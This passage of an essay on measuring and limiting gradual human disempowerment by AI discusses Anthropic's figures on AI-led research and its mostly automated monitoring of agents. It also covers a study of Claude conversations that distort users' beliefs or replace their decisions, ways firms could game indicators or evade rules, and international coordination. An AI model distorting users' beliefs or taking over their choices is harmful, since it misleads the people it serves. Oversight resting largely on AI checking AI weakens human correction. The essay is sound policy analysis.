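A government could, for example, survey the 500 largest companies about their latest acquisition, closure and big investment, asking which options software had ruled out and whether anyone had argued against its advice. The survey would need to define "mainly", because two honest companies might classify the same decision in opposite ways. This could happen with the earlier example of the battery plant, where directors chose among four sites after software had rejected 296.

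Payment companies could probably publish figures on unsupervised spending fairly soon, because the mandates that shopping agents carry already distinguish purchases the user approved at the time from those made under conditions set in advance. Those figures would leave out manufacturers' purchasing systems that pay suppliers by ordinary bank transfer, and such systems may well handle more money than household agents do.

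The length of legislation is a weak sign of AI influence, though anyone can measure it. People wrote both the Glass–Steagall banking act of 1933, which took up 37 pages, and the Dodd–Frank Act of 2010, which took up more than 800. A one-sentence law that let an AI system set every welfare payment would count as simple by this measure.

### Anthropic's 26 per cent

Anthropic has tried to measure something close to AI's share of decisions within its own company. Its September 2026 post, *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, covers how much of the company's AI research and development is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power.

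IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Anthropic measured AI's role in its internal AI research and development. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude investigated how the company carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model graded AI's part in it on a scale from no involvement to full autonomy. In August, Claude led about 26 per cent of the work, up from less than 1 per cent in February. It collaborated on or led more than 90 per cent, but did none with full autonomy.

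The rise may look steeper than the underlying change. If much of the work in February fell just short of the threshold between "collaborates" and "leads", a modest improvement could have moved a large part of it into the higher category. The grader is also a version of the system being assessed, and a different model might set the threshold elsewhere.

The share of tasks done by AI also may not reflect how much those tasks matter. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, describes the risk that AI starts making more consequential decisions, such as choosing the direction of research. If people kept three-quarters of the tasks but let AI make that choice, they would lose much of their influence over what the company builds.

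People look at very little of the work done by Anthropic's agents. According to IT之家, an automatic monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion agent decisions in August. Another system reviews finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, but only about 50 of those go to a person. This may be a sensible use of limited human attention, but it means that "human oversight" at Anthropic is mostly AI systems checking AI systems.

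Outsiders can't fully check such numbers yet. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had unusually good access when it examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. But METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, arguing that it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its overall conclusions and describe where the redactions mattered. Readers have to trust its judgement, though, and METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several organisations access comparable to that of its own risk assessors.

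Until governments require such data, companies decide what to reveal. According to *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the evidence on automated AI research depends almost wholly on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies".

In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose 14 metrics, including how often AI takes part in high-stakes decisions, how researchers spend their time, what AI systems have permission to do, and the share of research spending that goes to capital instead of people. They don't think any single metric is enough. For example, a rise in AI's use for high-stakes decisions would be much more worrying if reviewers were also finding more defects in its work. They recommend that companies report commercially sensitive figures confidentially to governments, which could then publish industry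 totals. This might satisfy companies that worry about competitors seeing their figures, but an industry total would hide a company that had automated much more than the others.

### Disempowerment in conversations with Claude

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues tried to measure loss of influence in individuals' lives. They analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025, using software that groups and summarises chats so that researchers needn't read them. They looked for conversations that could disempower someone by distorting their beliefs about reality, replacing their value judgements, or leading them to act against their own values.

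A small Claude model filtered out irrelevant chats, such as purely technical ones, and a larger one rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe for each kind of disempowerment. For example, distortion of belief might be rated severe if the AI confirms a user's suspicion of a government plot, and distortion of action if a user hands it many decisions across different parts of life.

The ratings measure potential harm, because it is rarely possible to tell from a transcript what someone did next or truly values. Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At 100 million conversations a day, that would be 76,000. The severe rates for distorted value judgements and actions were lower, but still above one in 10,000. The researchers also looked for signs of actual harm, such as a user regretting having sent a message that Claude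 had drafted. They found distorted beliefs in 0.048 per cent of conversations and distorted actions in 0.018 per cent. They consider these figures lower bounds because people often don't come back to report a regret.

These rates are less precise than they may appear. The larger model's ratings fell within one level of a human's more than 95 per cent of the time, but that measure counts a "moderate" case rated "severe" as agreement. Severe cases are so rare that even a low error rate can greatly affect the result. A rate of 0.076 per cent means about 1,140 conversations out of 1.5 million. If the model had wrongly rated one ordinary conversation in 2,000 as severe, those errors would account for about 750 of them.

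In a separate sample of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, moderate or severe potential for disempowerment became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues can't tell whether this happened because Claude changed, different people began to leave ratings, or users grew more willing to discuss their troubles.

The study measures something different from gradual disempowerment. Moderate or severe disempowerment potential appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1 per cent of those on software development, which made up about 40 per cent of use. Yet Claude replaces a great deal of human work in software. A company could dismiss all its programmers without any of its chats looking disempowering. Sharma and colleagues make a similar distinction, describing the disempowerment in Kulveit and colleagues' scenario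 as more permanent and structural.

### What happens when an indicator becomes a target

When a government bases rewards or penalties on a number, people start to manage the number. Economists call this Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, who observed it in British monetary policy in the 1970s. Suppose a law forbids AI from leading more than 25 per cent of a company's research tasks, and AI leads 260 out of 1,000. The company could record the same work differently, splitting some of its staff's tasks into smaller ones to add 300 human-led tasks to the total. AI would then lead 260 out of 1,300, or 20 per cent.

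| Target | How an institution could meet it without giving people more influence |
|---|---|
| Labour's share of GDP | Pay people for work that nobody needs |
| Share of corporate decisions made mainly by AI | Have a director choose between two options that the AI system prefers |
| Unsupervised AI spending | Ask a clerk to approve purchases in batches of 1,000 |
| Complexity of legislation | Pass short laws and leave the details to an AI system |
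| Disempowering conversations | Train the AI to add "but it's your decision" to a complete script |

An AI company would also have a commercial reason to game the measure of disempowering conversations instead of changing the product, because users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential. Users who had adopted a false belief still approved more often than average, presumably because they hadn't noticed it was false, but those who had come to regret an action approved much less often.

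Douglas says researchers still need to build a "representative portfolio of indicators" and ways to account for important things that are hard to measure. Combining the indicators into a single disempowerment index can hide a large change in one sector. Suppose an index weights ten sectors equally, and AI makes 10 per cent of the decisions in each. If the police then automate all their decisions, the index rises only from 10 to 19. A government should therefore publish figures for each sector separately, and have someone outside the institutions choose some of the measurements afterwards, so that nobody knows in advance which numbers to manipulate. Governments may resist because, as Douglas points out, they may have their own reasons to reduce human influence.

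### When breaking the rule pays

Kulveit and colleagues' point that costlier limits invite more evasion becomes an inequality for a firm guided only by money. If *G* is the gain from breaking the rule, *p* the chance that the authorities detect it and *F* the penalty, the firm complies only if

*p* × *F* > *G*.

If a firm stands to gain $20 million from evasion and has a 10 per cent chance of being caught, the penalty has to exceed $200 million to deter it. If the authorities also confiscate the gain when they catch the firm, the penalty still has to exceed $180 million, because the firm has a 90 per cent chance of keeping the $20 million. Raising the chance of detection to 50 per cent reduces the required penalty much more, to just over $40 million even without confiscation.

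Few AI laws allow penalties close to $200 million. California's Senate Bill 53 of 2025, which requires the largest AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, allows up to $1 million per violation. If the chance of detection is 10 per cent, a $1 million penalty outweighs gains of only up to $100,000, and the $12 million that Knight Capital paid would outweigh gains of up to $1.2 million. Small penalties can add up if each act counts separately. Penalties would reach $200 million after 20,000 unlawful therapy sessions at Illinois's maximum of $10,000 per violation, but only after 400,000 violations by an employer at the $500 in California's vetoed bill on dismissals.

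The EU's AI Act has larger penalties because they rise with a company's turnover. Once the duties for high-risk systems apply, a company that breaches them can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide yearly turnover, whichever is higher. For practices that the Act bans, the limits are €35 million and 7 per cent. A 3 per cent fine exceeds €200 million only for companies with a turnover above about €6.7 billion.

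Even the maximum fine of 3 per cent of turnover looks weak against what companies could gain by replacing people. At a 10 per cent chance of detection, the expected fine is at most 0.3 per cent of turnover. Suppose a company with a turnover of €10 billion spends a quarter of it on wages and could replace a fifth of that labour. It would save €400 million a year after paying €100 million for AI. The maximum fine is €300 million, so the company would gain from breaking the rule even if it were certain to pay that fine every year.

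Fines alone therefore can't enforce a rule that makes firms give up a lot of value. Authorities would also need the power to stop the activity, for example by withdrawing a licence or taking a product off the market. Courts could treat decisions as void if no person made them, so that an insurer couldn't rely on an unlawful refusal. Some directors may comply anyway because they fear scandal or prison, and many people obey laws because they are laws. But less scrupulous competitors can undercut the firms that obey.

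The inequality also leaves out lawful avoidance, which carries no penalty. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies to delegate authority to AI regardless of the "spirit, or letter, of the law", and a careful company would begin by violating only the spirit. For example, having a nominal owner or a director who signs everything may break no rule.

### How to find firms that break the rules

Audits and planted errors test a firm's disclosed reviewers. To detect a firm that falsely claims humans make its decisions, a regulator might look at what happens when the AI fails. For example, an insurer that normally issues 4,000 refusals a day might claim that its doctors decide every one. If the number falls to almost zero while its AI provider's service is down, the doctors were probably making few of the decisions. The regulator would only need to compare the insurer's records with the provider's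 list of outages. A firm could avoid detection by paying for a second provider, but the payments would leave a record that the regulator could find.

Employees are often the best source of evidence. The US securities regulator pays informants between 10 and 30 per cent of what it collects in cases worth more than $1 million, so a whistleblower would receive at least $20 million from a $200 million penalty. Automation gradually weakens this method, because a fraud that once needed fifty clerks may need only two engineers, both with valuable shares in the company. The chance of detection can therefore fall as the gain from evasion grows, which makes it harder to keep the expected penalty above the gain.

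### Why a country may not want to go first

Kulveit and colleagues argue that countries that rely on people for defence, economic development or regulation may fall behind those that give more power to AI. Suppose two countries start with equal economies, and one limits AI and grows by 2 per cent a year while the other grows by 5 per cent. After 20 years, the second country's economy would be about 79 per cent larger, and so would its military budget if both spent the same share of their economies on defence. The country that limited AI to avoid losing influence to its own AI systems might then lose influence to a foreign state.

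In an August 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin, David Duvenaud predicted that politicians would promise to keep humans in the loop and then fail to do so, because any governing party would face the same competitive pressure. He expected frustrated voters to choose somebody who promised it more firmly, with the same result. Duvenaud said that nobody ever held a referendum on whether to build nuclear weapons.

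This argument is strongest for armies and for industries that sell abroad. It is much weaker for services that people can use only where they live. Germany could require human judges, prison officers and tax inspectors without directly losing exports, because these services don't compete with foreign ones. Employing people would cost more, and higher taxes might slow Germany's growth a little. But the power to refuse matters most in the police and courts, so a country acting alone could still protect some of the most important kinds of participation.

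An agreement between countries would reduce the pressure in the other sectors, provided each could check that the others were complying. Because nobody can fine a great power, the main penalty for cheating is that the other countries stop complying too. That won't deter a government that expects to have an unbeatable lead by the time they find out. Fast detection therefore matters even more between states than within one.

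Computing power is the easiest thing to check, because large data centres use a great deal of electricity and few companies can make the most advanced chips. In September 2026, days before Anthropic published its measurements, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on leading developers to coordinate a slowdown. According to Wheatley, Anthropic regards compute as one of the most verifiable inputs to AI research and a possible means of achieving such a slowdown. But monitoring data centres can't show whether a ministry's staff or its AI system decides who gets a visa. Governments could probably verify compliance with a treaty that slowed the development of new models long before they could do so for one that preserved human participation. Institutions could still replace people with existing models during a slowdown.

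Some people propose having one international project, or one government, develop the most powerful AI to avoid competition. Douglas thinks a single nationalised laboratory would probably reduce racing and the risk of developers losing control of their systems, but it might also make a coup more likely and weaken citizens against the state. Douglas also warns against treating competition as the whole problem, because some technologies, like certain drugs, can make people act against their own interests even when nobody gains a competitive advantage.

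### When a large market can set terms

A country with many customers can sometimes spread its rules abroad without an international agreement. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this the "Brussels effect" because companies often follow European Union standards elsewhere. A company that earns €2 billion a year from European customers will comply with an EU rule that costs it €300 million. If making a separate European version would be awkward, it may sell the compliant one everywhere. The EU's rule on phone chargers helped push Apple to change the iPhone's socket worldwide in 2023.

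This works for rules about what reaches the customer. The EU could require every agent that buys or sells in Europe to name a human principal, or every high-risk system to have a working stop button, wherever the developer is based. The EU has much less power over how a foreign company runs itself. A Korean carmaker could sell legal cars in Europe while AI made all its investment decisions in Seoul. The EU could demand human directors as a condition of entry, but inspectors would have to verify compliance in Korea, and the Korean government might retaliate.

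Some treaties have used market access to deal with countries that don't join. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, restricted trade in those chemicals with non-members, which removed much of the advantage of staying out. A similar rule for AI might close a market to services from countries that don't require human oversight, although digital services are harder to stop at a border than physical goods.

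### Policy in Washington, Brussels and Beijing

The EU is the government best placed to set terms for others on AI, because it has the most ambitious limits and a market large enough to spread some of them abroad. But it has postponed its oversight duties for high-risk systems until at least December 2027, and its member governments want to give companies more room to automate decisions about contracts. The European Commission presented these changes as simplification that would help European businesses compete, so the fear of falling behind has already weakened the EU's rules.

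American policy puts even more weight on winning the AI race. The Trump administration titled its AI plan of July 2025 *Winning the Race*, and in December 2025 the president ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Limits such as Illinois's rule on therapy come from state laws. If the federal government gets those laws overturned, the United States will lose both the protections and most of its evidence about which ones work.

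China regulates AI heavily in some respects, requiring companies to label AI-generated content and register many public chatbots with the authorities, but these rules mainly help the state control information. In August 2025, its government set a goal for AI agents and devices to reach more than 70 per cent adoption by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. The adoption rate is close to a measure of AI influence, but the targets put officials under pressure to raise it rather than limit it.

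None of these policies aims to keep institutions dependent on people. The closest precedent for cooperation is the statement by Joe Biden and Xi Jinping on human control of nuclear weapons. Both sides gave up little by agreeing to it, because neither wanted a machine to start a nuclear war. The two countries are most likely to reach other agreements where both governments fear handing over control more than they fear falling behind. Systems that warn of a missile attack are one example, but such cases are rare in ordinary economic competition.

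### Stopgaps, and whether people will act in time

Companies have reasons to evade limits and countries have reasons not to adopt them, so Kulveit and colleagues conclude that such measures "will likely serve mostly as stopgaps". They still think these may be important steps towards more robust solutions. Douglas calls red tape against gradual disempowerment "basically doomed in the long term" but "pretty crucial in the short term". Its usefulness depends on finding barriers that are clear enough to enforce and do some good.

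Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, reaches a similar conclusion with a simulation. In the model, institutions neglect slow problems for visible crises, lose the staff who could think further ahead, and so delegate more to AI. The loss of human capacity to govern becomes irreversible in 15 to 20 years. Combining ways for people to contest decisions with guaranteed attention to high-impact problems delays this to 25 to 35 years but doesn't prevent it. The dates depend on assumptions about how institutions behave, so they aren't a forecast. The more useful idea is that measures for contesting decisions need skilled people to run them, and can fail for lack of such people when the measures are most needed.

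A delay helps only if someone uses the time. Douglas hopes that AI itself will make better government possible through superhuman mediation, new ways to make collective decisions, and methods of disclosing information without revealing secrets. Such methods might let a company prove to METR's readers that it was keeping a limit without exposing the kind of evidence that Anthropic redacted, or let a government prove the same to a rival. Without advances like these, a longer delay would mostly slow human disempowerment.

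Others doubt that the stopgaps will be needed for long, or at all. Douglas lists several common objections, including that people will have strong incentives to solve the problem and can use aligned AI to help them. On this view, citizens with excellent AI advisers would see the danger coming and act. Some evidence supports this. Unions have already blocked bills on driverless vehicles, several states have limited AI in health insurance, and the head of a leading AI company has publicly asked for a slowdown. According to The Decoder, Anthropic wants the world to have a way to pause AI development.

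However, companies and countries may not act on a problem they foresee if each does better by carrying on, no matter what the others do. Carbon dioxide emissions kept rising despite clear warnings in the same decades that produced the Montreal Protocol. People acted much faster to protect the ozone layer, where a few companies made the harmful chemicals and could sell substitutes, than to cut fossil fuel use, which meant giving up far more. Replacing human labour looks more like the fossil fuel problem, because so much of the economy stands to gain from it.

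Many people will probably notice gradual disempowerment, as optimists expect, but they may not notice early enough to respond. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and its main oversight duties won't apply until December 2027, more than six and a half years later. By comparison, the share of Anthropic's research led by Claude rose from under 1 per cent to 26 per cent in six months.
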